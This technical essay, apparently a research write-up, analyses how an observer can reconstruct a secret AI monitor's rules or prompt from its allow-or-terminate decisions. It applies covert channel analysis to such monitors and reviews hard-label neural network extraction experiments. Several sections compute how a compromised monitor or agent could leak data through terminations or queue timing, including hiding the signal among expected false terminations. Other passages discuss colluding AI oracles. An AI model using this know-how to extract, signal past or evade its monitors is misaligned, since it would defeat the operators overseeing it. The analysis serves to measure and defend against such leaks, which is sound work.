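Suppose a monitor gives each action *d* scores, such as its cost and reach. It multiplies each score by a secret weight, adds the results, and terminates the agent if the total passes a cutoff. The boundary between allowed and terminated actions is then flat, which means a line for two scores and a plane for three. Each side of the boundary is called a halfspace.

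If a flat boundary runs through the middle of the inputs, so that the monitor terminates half of them, an observer can learn it with on the order of *d* log(1/ε) queries, where ε is the share of inputs on which the observer's copy may disagree with the monitor. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025) explain in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* that the observer cannot do much better, because describing the boundary that accurately takes about *d* log(1/ε) bits and each decision supplies at most one. For *d* = 100 scores and ε = 1%, the formula gives 100 × log₂ 100, or about 664 queries. The theory establishes only how the number of queries grows, so the true number could be several times larger or smaller. An observer who learns from random inputs instead of choosing them needs on the order of *d*/ε decisions, or 10,000.

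A termination cap protects this kind of boundary far better than it protects a threshold. If a boundary takes 664 bits to describe, a run capped at ten terminations would need at least 2⁶⁶ decisions to reveal all of it.

Real monitors rarely terminate half of their inputs. If a monitor terminates a share *p* of them, an observer who tries ordinary inputs needs about 1/*p* queries to see the first termination. The total number of queries becomes roughly the smaller of 1/*p* and 1/ε, plus *d* times a power of log(1/ε). The 1/ε appears because a copy that never terminates anything is already accurate enough for an observer who can accept an error larger than *p*. Extreme inputs could shorten the search in theory, but Diakonikolas and colleagues found that even a tiny amount of noise makes them useless. An observer who already has a few examples of terminated inputs can skip the search.

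The number of queries also depends on whether observers can write their own inputs. An observer who can only choose from a fixed pool, for instance by resubmitting recorded actions, needs on the order of *d*/*p* queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 scores and one termination per 1,000 inputs, that is about 100,000. Diakonikolas and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that, in many dimensions, two randomly chosen inputs are almost always nearly at right angles, so finding one terminated input helps little in finding the next. The observer has to collect about *d* terminated inputs before their average points towards the boundary. Choosing cleverly from the pool helps only if the pool is exponentially large.

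### Observers and monitors that make mistakes

So far the monitor has never made a mistake, and the observer has mostly wanted certainty. Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, gives a lower bound without either assumption:

*n* ≥ ((1 − *e*) log₂ *K* − 1) / *I*

Here *n* is the number of queries and *K* is the number of candidate secrets, all equally likely at the start. *e* is the probability that the observer names the wrong secret, and *I* is the most information, in bits, that a single decision can reveal about the secret.

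*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) explains the inequality by bounding the uncertainty left after an observer guesses the secret from *K* candidates. Learning whether the guess is right resolves at most one bit. If it is wrong, which happens with probability *e*, at most log₂ *K* bits remain. The decisions must have supplied the rest of the information needed to identify the secret, and *n* decisions supply at most *n* × *I* bits. The bound also holds when the observer chooses each query after seeing earlier decisions, as long as each decision depends only on the secret and the current query.

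Suppose an observer wants to identify one of a million equally likely policies with a 5% chance of error. Log₂ of a million is 19.93, and with that allowance for error, the observer needs at least 18 queries if each decision supplies a full bit. If the monitor gives the wrong answer at random 10% of the time, each decision supplies at most 1 − H(0.1), or about 0.53 bits, and the minimum rises to 34. These errors less than double the minimum number of queries, but they would make the monitor far less useful.

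A monitor that stops permanently at its first termination violates the condition that answers be independent. The transcript count still applies and gives a much stronger bound, showing that a 95% chance of success requires at least 949,999 decisions.

An observer searching for a threshold can come close to the minimum number of queries given by Fano's inequality. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) describes a method that starts with every position equally likely, then repeatedly queries the most informative position and updates the probabilities after each answer. As the number of positions grows, the number of queries approaches log₂ of the number of positions, divided by *I*. For 1,000 positions and 10% noise, this main term is about 19 queries, compared with 10 for a perfect monitor. In experiments with a billion positions, the method used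 2.3 times fewer queries than a binary search that repeats each question.

Their method also works when answers become less reliable near the threshold, as a language model's answers might. The observer then looks for a position where the probability of termination is close to a chosen value, such as one half. The exact position may be very hard to find, but an observer who only wants to predict decisions has little need for it.

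The two kinds of mistake can occur at different rates. If Claude Code's classifier made independent errors at the rates Anthropic measured, each decision could supply at most about 0.64 bits. In practice, a model may make the same mistake every time it sees the same input, and such a mistake is part of the boundary rather than noise that hides it.

The same bound applies to lists of forbidden words. Suppose a monitor terminates any message that contains at least one of ten secret words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are C(10,000, 10) possible lists, so identifying the right one takes about 111 bits. *Non-adaptive probabilistic group testing with noisy measurements* (2011) derives the Fano bound for this problem, which first arose in medicine, where laboratories test pooled samples from many patients. With 10% noise and a 5% chance of error, the bound is 197 queries, far fewer than the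 10,000 or so needed to test each word separately. A word list is less protected than a secret phrase, which the observer has to guess one attempt at a time, because a single permission can clear every word in a message.

### From decisions to instructions

To apply the bound to a monitor's instructions, an operator needs to know how uncertain the observer is about them. Claude Shannon estimated the uncertainty of English at about one bit per character by asking people to guess the next letter of a text. At that rate, a 3,000-character prompt holds very roughly 3,000 bits of information. A computer stores it in 24,000 bits, but most of those are predictable from the rest.

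Language models can now repeat Shannon's prediction experiment at scale. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports 2.56 nats (about 3.7 bits) per token, or 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character at three to four characters per token. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that web text becomes steadily more predictable as a model sees more of it, and that this is still happening at about 10,000 characters. The estimate of 3,000 bits is probably too high, because the later parts of a long prompt add less uncertainty than the opening, and instructions for a monitor are more formulaic than most web pages.

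If the figure is right, recovering the exact prompt with a 5% chance of error would take at least 2,849 error-free decisions, or about 5,400 with 10% noise. Capping terminations at ten would rule out exact recovery in practice, because even a million decisions could then carry at most 178 bits.

Those numbers are for an observer who knows only that the prompt is in English. If the operator took it from a million known templates, the observer needs only 20 bits, and 20 well-chosen decisions could be enough without a cap.

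Even an unlimited number of decisions cannot distinguish two wordings that share a boundary, such as Schneider's two versions of one policy. More generally, the transcript cannot contain more information about the instructions than the boundary does (the data processing inequality). But if only one template known to the observer produces the observed boundary, finding the boundary also reveals that template's full text, including sentences that never affect a decision.

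An observer who only wants to predict the monitor's decisions can ignore the wording of its instructions. Suppose the observer has a list of candidate rules that includes the true one, and picks any rule that agrees with *n* randomly chosen decisions. A rule that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time agrees with all *n* with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a million candidates, about 1,700 decisions give 95% confidence that the chosen rule is at least 99% accurate. With 2³⁰⁰⁰ candidates, enough to cover the 3,000-character prompt, the observer needs about 207,000 decisions. A busy monitor could produce that many in a day, although searching through so many candidates would be much harder.

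Close alternatives also make the observer's task easier if an approximate answer is good enough. Scarlett and Cevher give a version of Fano's inequality for this case. If a million templates fall into groups of 1,000 that produce nearly the same decisions, identifying the right group takes about ten bits, compared with about 20 for the exact template.

However, an observer can predict a monitor's decisions accurately on ordinary inputs and still know very little about its boundary. Angluin's secret phrase is an extreme case. Identifying a 128-bit phrase with certainty can take 2¹²⁸ − 1 queries, but about 18,000 random examples are enough to produce, with 95% confidence, a rule that is wrong on at most 1% of inputs. The rule may contain the wrong phrase and still be this accurate, because the right one rarely appears in the inputs. Likewise, if a monitor terminates one ordinary action in 1,000,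 a copy that allows everything is 99.9% accurate but contains no information about the boundary. To estimate how much has leaked, an operator should therefore measure an observer's accuracy separately on the inputs that the monitor terminates.

### Identity leakage and the limits of NP-hardness

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) uses version spaces to measure how much a fairness audit reveals. The auditor wants to know whether a model, such as one that approves loans, favours some groups, while the model's owner wants to keep the model secret. The auditor submits one applicant from each group and receives only the differences between the decisions. With two groups, the difference is −1, 0 or +1, and a 0 does not show whether the model approved both applicants or neither.

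They define identity leakage as log₂(|*H*| / |*V*|), where |*H*| is the number of candidate models at the start and |*V*| is the number still in the version space. An audit that cuts 1,000 candidates to 20 leaks 5.64 bits. When all candidates are equally likely and the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the average identity leakage over all transcripts is the mutual information. Identity leakage can also be calculated for a single log. An operator could list plausible versions of a monitor's instructions, eliminate those that the log contradicts, and calculate the leakage from the number that remain.

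In Ajarra and Basu's experiments, their method leaked less than an audit that reconstructs the model first. The caption to that comparison describes leakage as the number of individual decisions revealed, not bits. An answer of +1 reveals both decisions in the pair, and an answer with three possible values can carry up to 1.58 bits, more than a yes or no. Ajarra and Basu also point out that hiding individual decisions is not enough if the auditor can choose any pair. If a classifier always gives opposite answers to opposite inputs, a query that pairs an input with its opposite reveals the decision on each.

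They prove that extracting a model from these restricted queries is NP-hard. This means that an efficient method for solving every case of the problem would also give efficient solutions to a large family of problems for which none are known. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

The appendix proves a narrower result. Given a list of candidate models, a list of permitted queries and a budget, the problem is to decide whether some set of queries within the budget would distinguish every pair of candidates. Ajarra and Basu show that this is at least as hard as minimum test cover, a known problem of choosing a few tests that together tell every pair of objects apart. They turn each test into a pair of invented applicants, who receive different decisions if the test is positive and the same decision if it is negative. Since these answers take only two values, the same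 argument covers an allow-or-terminate monitor.

The proof shows that it is hard to choose a small set of queries in advance, which is a different problem from recovering the model. In the proof's cases, an observer who can submit every permitted query can recover the model by eliminating the candidate rules that do not fit the answers. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 queries, this takes at most ten million comparisons, which is trivial for a computer. An observer who chooses queries one at a time only has to distinguish the true rule from the others, rather than distinguish every pair of candidates.

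The observer does not need the smallest possible set of queries. A simple method is to repeatedly pick the query that separates the most pairs of candidates not yet separated. By a standard result on covering problems, with 1,000 candidates this method never needs more than about 14 times the minimum number of queries. NP-hardness also concerns the worst case. It means that some combinations of candidates and queries are hard (assuming, as most computer scientists do, that NP-hard problems have no efficient general solution), but it does not show that any particular operator's rules are among them. Experiments on real models are a better guide to how hard extraction is.

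Angluin describes a hardness result that depends on the form in which the learner must write the rule. The rules in question apply when at least one of *k* combinations of conditions holds, where *k* is a fixed number greater than one. A learner that can only propose complete rules in this same form and receive counterexamples cannot efficiently identify every such rule, unless all problems in NP can be solved efficiently. But every such rule is equivalent to a list of requirements that must all hold, each of which can be met in at most *k* ways. If the learner may propose rules in that second form, it can efficiently find an equivalent rule and reproduce every decision.

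## Covert channel analysis: bits per second, official limits and what they miss

Counting a monitor's decisions shows how much it can leak, but not how fast. Since the 1980s, US security standards have rated leaks in bits per second, using a procedure called covert channel analysis. The analyst assumes that a sender and a receiver have agreed on a code and are trying to pass a secret as fast as they can. Here the sender could be a compromised monitor or the agent it watches.

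*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) describes how to analyze covert channels in computers meant to hold US government secrets at several levels of classification. The National Computer Security Center, which published the guide, wanted manufacturers to find the covert channels in their systems, calculate each channel's maximum rate, deal with each under a stated policy, and produce evidence that they had done so.

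### Finding the shared resource

Gligor describes a covert channel as a variable inside the system, an operation that can change it and an operation that can detect the change. One example is the table in which a Unix system records the files in use, which has limited space. A program with secret data can fill the table or leave a gap, and a program without clearance can then try to open a file. The attempt fails if the table is full, so each attempt gives the second program one bit. On a desktop computer of the time, this channel could carry about 48 bits per second.

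To find such variables, analysts can draw up a shared resource matrix, a method that Kemmerer proposed in 1983. Each row is an operation, and each column is something that several operations use. The analyst enters M where an operation modifies the item and R where it reads it. For an allow-or-terminate monitor, the matrix is small:

| Operation | Instructions | Submitted action | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
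| Operator writes the instructions | M | | |
| Agent submits an action | | M | |
| Monitor decides | R | R | M |
| Observer sees the decision | R* | R* | R |

The starred entries are indirect reads, which the analyst adds afterwards. The decision depends on both the instructions and the submitted action, so an observer who sees the decision indirectly reads both. Any column that contains both an M and an R may indicate a channel. The instructions column shows the leak of the monitor's secret. The submitted-action column shows a path from the agent to the observer through the monitor's decision, which is the shared resource.

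An analyst can dismiss a potential channel if the two parties are already allowed to communicate openly, if nothing useful could pass through it, or if the sender and receiver are the same program. An observer with the full log can read the agent's commands directly, so signalling through terminations would add nothing. The channel matters for an observer who sees less, such as a customer who can tell only whether the agent is online.

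A matrix misses any operation that the description it is based on leaves out. Gligor compared a matrix based on the manuals for Xenix, a version of Unix, with an automated analysis of the source code. The matrix missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. Even the source code is an incomplete description of a monitor built on a language model, because it shows how a decision reaches the log but not what the model bases the decision on. An analyst would have to assume that the decision may depend on anything the model reads, including confidential files in the agent's record.

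### Finding a scenario of use

Many of the flows such methods flag are harmless. When analysts examined SCOMP, a secure Honeywell system, their tool flagged 68 information flows, and only 14 caused covert channels. To show that a channel is real, the analyst has to describe how a sender and a receiver could use it.

With a monitor, the sender might be an agent that works on confidential data, and the receiver an outside partner who can see only whether the agent is running. The agent knows of one action that the monitor allows and another that gets the agent terminated, and the operator restarts it after every termination. The agent can therefore send its partner one of two signals by choosing its next action. It can do this even if the monitor stops every forbidden action, as the operator intended.

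If the operator never restarts the agent, the first termination ends the message. Gligor uses the term "transient channel" for a channel that passes a fixed amount of data and then ceases to exist. Rate calculations normally exclude such channels, but Gligor advised analysing any that could leak a large volume of data.

### Capacity when a termination takes longer than a permission

Suppose the monitor takes 1 second to allow an action, while a termination and restart together take 60 seconds. If the sender used both signals equally often, each bit would take 30.5 seconds on average, and the channel would carry about 2,800 bits a day. The sender can increase this rate by using termination less often.

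Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, worked out the best possible rate in 1948 for channels of this kind, such as the telegraph, whose dots are shorter than its dashes. Let N(*t*) be the number of different messages that take exactly *t* seconds to send. Every message ends in either a permission or a termination, so:

N(*t*) = N(*t* − 1) + N(*t* − 60)

For long messages, N(*t*) grows like *X*ᵗ for some number *X*. Putting this into the equation and dividing by *X*ᵗ gives 1 = *X*⁻¹ + *X*⁻⁶⁰. Picking out one of N(*t*) messages takes log₂ N(*t*) bits, so the capacity *C*, in bits per second, is log₂ *X*. In general, for signals that take *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, that may follow one another in any order, and that always arrive correctly:

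2^(−*C t*₁) + 2^(−*C t*₂) + … = 1

If both signals took 1 second, *C* would be 1 bit per second. If a permission takes 1 second and a restart takes 60, *C* is about 0.07 bits per second, or some 6,300 bits a day. The table shows how the capacity changes with the length of a restart if a permission still takes 1 second. Its last column uses the earlier rough estimate that a 3,000-character prompt holds 3,000 bits.

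| Termination and restart | Bits per second | Bits per day | Time to send 3,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 | 86,400 | 50 minutes |
| 10 seconds | 0.26 | 22,500 | 3.2 hours |
| 1 minute | 0.073 | 6,300 | 11.5 hours |
| 10 minutes | 0.012 | 1,000 | 3 days |
| 1 hour | 0.0025 | 220 | 14 days |

With one-minute restarts, a compromised monitor could send its whole prompt in less than half a day. Increasing the restart time 60-fold, to an hour, cuts the capacity only about 29-fold. The sender partly compensates by terminating less often, so the position of each termination carries more information.

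When restarts take one minute, sending at the highest rate means that about one decision in 20 is a termination, or nearly 1,100 a day, which most operators would notice. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) describes a general trade-off in which a hidden signal is easier to detect the further it departs from innocent behaviour, and a sender can reduce the departure only by sending less.

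A compromised monitor can hide its signal among expected false terminations with a moderate loss of capacity. Suppose an operator expects false terminations on 0.4% of actions, the rate at which Claude Code's classifier wrongly blocked harmless ones. A monitor that made no genuine mistakes could deliberately terminate actions at that rate, about 280 a day, and still send about 2,600 bits a day. Sending the 3,000-bit prompt would take about 27 hours.

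### Noise from false terminations

An ordinary monitor makes mistakes, and a false termination garbles a message that an agent is sending through it. Gligor told analysts to ignore noise when calculating a channel's highest rate. Other programs on a machine can cut the rate by up to about 75%, but they may not be running when someone uses the channel.

*Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) examines the effect of noise in a database that keeps copies of its less secret data at higher levels of secrecy. A user at the lowest level can change an entry only if every higher user votes to commit the change. A single vote to abort cancels it, and the low user learns only the outcome. A high user can therefore send a 1 by voting to abort, which always works. To send a 0, the high user votes to commit, but the low user receives a 1 if anyone else aborts. Engineers call a channel where errors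 affect only one of the two signals a Z-channel.

With 13 other voters who each abort 10% of the time, the capacity falls from 1 bit per vote to about 0.15. But an honest user would need an average of nearly five attempts to change an entry.

A monitor's false terminations have the same one-sided effect, and they also waste time. Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang (1996), in *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel*, extended Shannon's equation to cover this. They had in mind programs that share a processor, where a job takes one unit of time if the other program is idle and two if it is busy. Let the short signal take *t*₁ seconds and arrive correctly with probability *p*, and otherwise turn into the long one, with probability *q* = 1 − *p*. The long signal takes *t*₂ seconds and always arrives correctly. Then:

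2^(−*C t*₂) + *p q*^(*q*/*p*) 2^(−*C t*₁) = 1

Without noise, the factor *p q*^(*q*/*p*) is 1, and the equation is Shannon's.

For the monitor with one-minute restarts, a false termination rate of 0.4% reduces the capacity from 6,300 bits a day to about 5,600. A rate of 10% reduces it to about 2,400, a loss of 62%. The loss would be only 24% if both signals took the same time, but each false termination also uses up a minute. Honest users lose those minutes too, so at the 10% rate their average action would take 6.9 seconds instead of 1.

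These figures assume that false terminations happen at random. If a monitor always terminates on a particular harmless action, a sender can avoid that action and lose nothing.

One-sided errors can also mislead an operator who tests how much a channel still carries. A common shortcut is to measure the share *a* of bits that the receiver gets right and report the capacity as 1 − H(*a*). *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) warns that this shortcut can make a closed channel look slightly open, because accuracy in a finite test is rarely exactly 50%. The paper recommends calculating the mutual information from the full record of bits sent and received.

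For a monitor, the shortcut can underestimate the leak, which is the more dangerous error. With a false termination rate of 10% and equal numbers of 0s and 1s, the receiver is right 95% of the time. The shortcut converts this to 0.71 bits per decision, but the mutual information is 0.76 bits.

### Timing through a queue

A monitor that never terminates anything can still pass information from an agent to an observer if the observer can see when each action finishes. The agent chooses when to submit its actions, and they wait in line while the monitor checks them one at a time. Each check takes a random amount of time, which partly scrambles the agent's timing.

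*Bits through queues* (Anantharam and Verdú, 1996) shows that the capacity of such a queue is lowest when the checking times follow an exponential distribution, meaning that a check in progress is equally likely to finish at any moment, however long it has already taken. Even then, the queue can carry 1/*e* nats, or about 0.53 bits, per average checking time. If a check takes 1 second on average, that is about 46,000 bits a day, seven times what the decisions of the monitor with one-minute restarts could carry.

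The timing of decisions can carry information in addition to the decisions themselves. In an earlier paper of the same name (1994), Anantharam and Verdú showed that a link handling a certain number of one-bit packets per second has a capacity higher than that number of bits per second, because the spacing of the packets carries information as well as their contents.

An agent that waits for each decision before it acts again knows when each check ended. It can therefore submit every action to an empty queue, so that only one random checking time separates its signal from what the observer sees. Anantharam and Verdú proved that this feedback does not raise the capacity when checking times are exponential. Sahasranand and Tchamkerten (2023), in *Feedback Increases the Capacity of Queues with Bounded Service Times*, proved that it raises the capacity whenever the checking time has an upper limit,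 as it would in a monitor with a timeout.

These results cover messages sent by the agent, with the monitor adding only noise, so they don't measure how fast the monitor's own instructions leak. They also assume an observer with a perfect clock. How precisely real observers can measure delays has to be determined by experiment.

### The Orange Book limits and SC-31

The US Department of Defense published its criteria for trusted computer systems, known as the Orange Book, in 1983 and adopted them as a standard in 1985. One section, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, sets out how fast a channel has to be before it is a concern. (Official documents call this rate "bandwidth", a usage that Moskowitz and Kang criticised because the word already has another meaning in engineering.)

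The guideline classes a rate above 100 bits per second as high. Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and the Department thought a system should not be called secure if it could leak information as fast as a common device normally sent it. Channels below 1 bit per second are acceptable in most settings, because every such system has some slow channels embedded deep in its design that would be expensive to fix. Where possible, the system should be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds.

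The monitor with one-minute restarts, at 0.07 bits per second, is below the two lower limits. Under the guideline, it would be acceptable in most settings without an audit, although it could leak a whole prompt in less than a day.

Gligor pointed out that the limits of 1 and 0.1 bits per second did not rest on any specific policy, and argued that the right limit depends on the secret. A system that processes 10,000 classified satellite images might have a channel of 10,000 bits per second. Leaking one image would take about 200 seconds, so the channel could leak fewer than 0.2% of the images in an hour, which Gligor considered negligible. But if a system generates 64-bit encryption keys that are each used for eight hours, a channel of only 0.1 bits per second could leak a key in under 11 minutes. For that system, Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, so that each key would expire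 before all of it could leak.

The same reasoning gives a limit for a monitor's prompt. If the prompt holds 3,000 bits and must stay secret for 30 days, the channel can carry no more than about 0.001 bits per second. The monitor with one-minute restarts exceeds that limit about sixtyfold.

The official limits also apply to each channel separately. Gligor recommended accounting for channels that a sender can use together, although the standard did not require it. Fourteen copies of this monitor, running in parallel with the same prompt, could together leak just over 1 bit per second while each stayed far below the limit.

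Current US guidance lets each organisation set its own limit on covert channel rates. Under *SC-31*, a control in NIST's security catalogue, an organisation identifies potential covert channels and estimates the highest rate of each. Optional additions cover testing which channels someone could exploit, reducing their rates to values the organisation chooses, and measuring the rates in normal operation. None of NIST's baselines, the standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, includes SC-31, so an organisation can meet even the high baseline without analysing its covert channels.

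NIST considers covert channel analysis worthwhile where information might cross between security domains, for example when a system holds export-controlled data and connects to outside networks. An AI agent with confidential files and web access is in a similar position. For channels it cannot close, *AgenticOS* aims for a rate that is "difficult to exploit in practice".

### Zero capacity does not mean zero leakage

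Capacity is a long-run average, so it can miss a short message. Moskowitz and Kang illustrated this with a noiseless channel that takes twice as long to send each successive bit. The first bit takes 1 clock tick, the second takes 2 and the third takes 4, so sending *n* bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks. The average rate falls towards zero as the message gets longer, which makes the capacity zero, yet the channel delivers 4 bits in 15 ticks. Another of their channels also has zero capacity, but it sends 100 bits perfectly in the first tick and only noise afterwards.

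A monitor that shuts down permanently at its first termination can leak at most log₂(*n* + 1) bits over *n* decisions. The average per decision approaches zero as *n* grows, so its capacity is zero by the official measure. But at one decision per second, it can leak 10 bits in about 17 minutes, enough to identify one of 1,024 known policies. Any fixed cap on the number of terminations also reduces the capacity to zero without preventing such short leaks.

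Moskowitz and Kang proposed a small message criterion for use alongside capacity. The people responsible for a system decide how long a message they will let leak, in bits, how quickly and how accurately. For example, they might rule out any leak of 10 bits within a week at 95% accuracy. Moskowitz and Kang did not set values themselves, and they expected the criterion to become stricter for more sensitive messages.

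Transcript counting can be used to apply this criterion because it bounds the bits that can leak in any period, however short. The required fidelity is harder to set because it depends on the secret. A key with several wrong bits may be useless, but a rough paraphrase of a monitor's instructions could be nearly as valuable as the exact text.

### When a few bits are enough

Schroeder de Witt (2026) argued in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that even a correct limit on bits may fail to limit harm. The argument returns to Lampson's service, which could hide a customer's data in the bill it sends. An ordinary program has no reason to leak one part of the data rather than another, so a few bits would probably be a useless fragment. But if the service and its owner can both reason strategically, the service can work out which single fact would hurt the customer most, such as whether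 the customer is likely to default on a loan. The owner can predict that choice from the same general knowledge. Since both already know the question, the channel only has to carry the answer, which may be one bit.

Information theory has always allowed for data compression that uses shared knowledge as the codebook, and Schroeder de Witt agreed that this is an example. But he argued that the danger lies in what the compression preserves. Strategic agents keep whatever does the most damage, and a limit on bits does not measure damage.

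On this view, a limit on leakage also limits harm only if the sender is not strategic, the sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge needed to settle on a harmful fact, or the remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them. Ordinary reductions in capacity often meet the last condition when the harm is spread over many bits, as in a long document that is damaging only as a whole. When a single yes or no is enough to do the damage, meeting that condition requires the channel to carry less than one bit in total, but one decision by an allow-or-terminate monitor can already carry one bit.

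A capacity below the entropy of the fact may still be too high. In the earlier example of instructions A and B, a decision carried less than half a bit on average, but a termination settled the question completely. Schroeder de Witt came closer to the right standard elsewhere in the note by requiring that the channel carry almost no information about the harmful fact.

It is hard to dispute that bits do not measure harm, and Gligor makes the same point with satellite images and encryption keys. It is more doubtful that two AI agents with no prior agreement would settle on the same damaging fact, which Schroeder de Witt supported with game theory, not an experiment. An observer who can choose the queries doesn't need this coordination. To find out whether a monitor checks outgoing email, the observer can submit an outgoing email and learn the answer from one decision, without the monitor's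 cooperation.

Some AI safety proposals depend on the opposite assumption, that a few bits are safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, considered an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. They assumed that it is arbitrarily intelligent and wants to escape, and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it. Their low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that its designers believe are safe. In the most extreme version, the list is "yes" and "no". Alternatively, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter messages.

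Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted to protect people who are not cooperating with the oracle. Designers can review a short list of possible answers in advance and consider how someone might react to each. In Schroeder de Witt's case, the receiver is the sender's partner, and neither "yes" nor "no" is dangerous to read. The harm comes from the link between the answer and a secret, so designers cannot find it by inspecting the list. Even if a low-bandwidth oracle cannot manipulate its users, it may still be able to leak one damaging fact to an accomplice.

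Armstrong and O'Rourke also warned that answers that are safe individually may be dangerous in combination. Suppose designers trust any message of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer. They could ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second, but the two might collude, and nobody has checked the 10-bit combinations. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow this only if the designers can verify and reward the first half before asking for the second, so that neither oracle gains by planning beyond its own answer. A monitor that makes a decision every second gives only one-bit answers, but no person could verify each one before the next.

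## Experiments that rebuild a hidden model or prompt from its answers

An image classifier that returns only a label, such as "dog" or "car", resembles an allow-or-terminate monitor. If it has two labels, each answer carries at most one bit. Cryptographers have studied for several years how much of such a classifier they can rebuild from its labels, and their experiments give an idea of how far practical attacks fall short of the counting limits.

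### From numerical scores to bare labels

The classifiers in these experiments are simple neural networks. Numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, pass through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The last layer gives every label a score, and the network returns the highest-scoring label.

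*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab et al., 2024) traces the extraction problem to the early 1990s. In 1991, Baum described a method for learning networks of up to four neurons from the labels of chosen inputs. The freedom to choose inputs matters because, as Blum and Rivest showed two years later, even deciding whether some three-neuron network fits a fixed set of examples is NP-hard.

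Later researchers made faster progress by using more than labels. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov attacked a network with about 100,000 parameters (weights and constants) using its exact numerical scores. Such attacks need scores with 64 bits of precision, so one score can take up 64 times as much space as a yes-or-no answer.

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) introduced the first attack in this line of work that needs only labels. According to Carlini and colleagues, the attack worked only on two-label classifiers, its running time grew exponentially, and it was tested only on networks with no more than four neurons.

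Carlini and colleagues claimed to do the same job in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows as a fixed power of the network's size instead of multiplying with each added neuron. Their method uses the shape of the boundary between two labels, which is flat except for bends where a neuron switches on or off. From each bend, the attacker can work out most of the weights of the neuron that caused it, and a second bend from the same neuron usually supplies the rest. A separate statistical test finds the neuron's sign, meaning the side of the bend where the neuron is switched on. Once the attacker knows one layer, the same procedure works on the next.

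They tested this on a network with 3,072 inputs, 832 hidden neurons in four layers and 935,370 parameters, trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. They recovered the weights, usually to 18 or more binary digits, and all the signs. But they calculated the boundary's slopes from the network's weights instead of measuring them with queries, and they assumed that all earlier layers were already known perfectly. They also did not sort the bends by neuron, which they expected to take weeks for a million bends. They measured the work in bends rather than queries, and the number ranged from a few thousand for the early layers to millions for the later ones.

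Even in theory, the method cannot find the weights of a neuron that does not affect the boundary. For the same reason, a monitor's decisions cannot reveal any sentence in its instructions that never changes a decision.

### Neurons that almost never switch

The polynomial-time claim depends on an attacker being able to find bends for every neuron with a reasonable number of queries. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, tested that assumption on 20-layer networks with 256 neurons in each hidden layer, trained to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. Some neurons in the deeper layers were on for almost every input, and others were almost always off. The chance of finding the most one-sided neuron in its rarer state fell exponentially with depth.

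They also collected a million bends and found that each neuron's share of them was roughly proportional to how often it switched. A neuron that switches on one input in a billion would therefore take about a billion attempts to find.

An attacker can ignore a neuron that is always off, because it passes on only zeros. A neuron that is always on affects every later layer, so leaving it out distorts the weights the attacker recovers next. In experiments with one always-on neuron missing, collecting more bends reduced the error at first but eventually stopped helping.

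Ito and colleagues proposed a way around the problem. A neuron that never switches off only multiplies and adds, so an attacker can merge its weights with those of the next layer, where bends are easier to find. The copy gives the same answers as the original as long as the merged neurons stay on and the ignored ones stay off. If 100 such neurons each behave differently on at most one input in a million, the copy is wrong on at most one input in 10,000.

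The dispute is therefore mostly about exact recovery. For deep networks of this plain kind, finding every weight can take an exponential number of queries, but building a nearly perfect copy may not. Ito and colleagues called both their attack and the original "entirely theoretical", because both assume the attacker can measure each bend without error.

A monitor's instructions may include a clause that applies about as rarely as these neurons switch. Like Angluin's secret phrase, the clause would be hard to find and would seldom affect a prediction, but an operator may have written it specifically for the rare inputs it covers.

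### Extraction without inside knowledge

In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (August 2026), Chen, Tang and colleagues greatly reduced the time needed to sort bends. For a network with the same layout as Carlini and colleagues' main example, they estimated that the original method would need about 94 years to sort 100,000 bends for the first layer. Their own method took 6.4 hours for the whole first layer, although they still used inside knowledge to find the bends.

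They worked without that help on a smaller network with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons each. They recovered the weights of the first two layers, apart from the signs, and of 26 of the 64 neurons in the third. The first layer took about 21 million queries, the second 1.8 billion and the third 4.9 billion.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, then carried out the whole attack on trained networks using only labels. Their networks had 784 inputs, ten labels and four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. They recovered every neuron except those that were on for at most 1% of random inputs. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 test inputs, which were random noise rather than pictures of digits or clothes. The recovered weights are stronger evidence that the copies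 were close, since the largest error in any hidden neuron's normalised weights was about one part in 100,000.

Carlini and colleagues had also added a demonstration without inside knowledge, on a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Ito and colleagues pointed out that this network had never been trained. Its designers had given it a special structure that makes the signs much easier to recover.

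| Experiment | Network | Queries or bends | What the researchers recovered | Inside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
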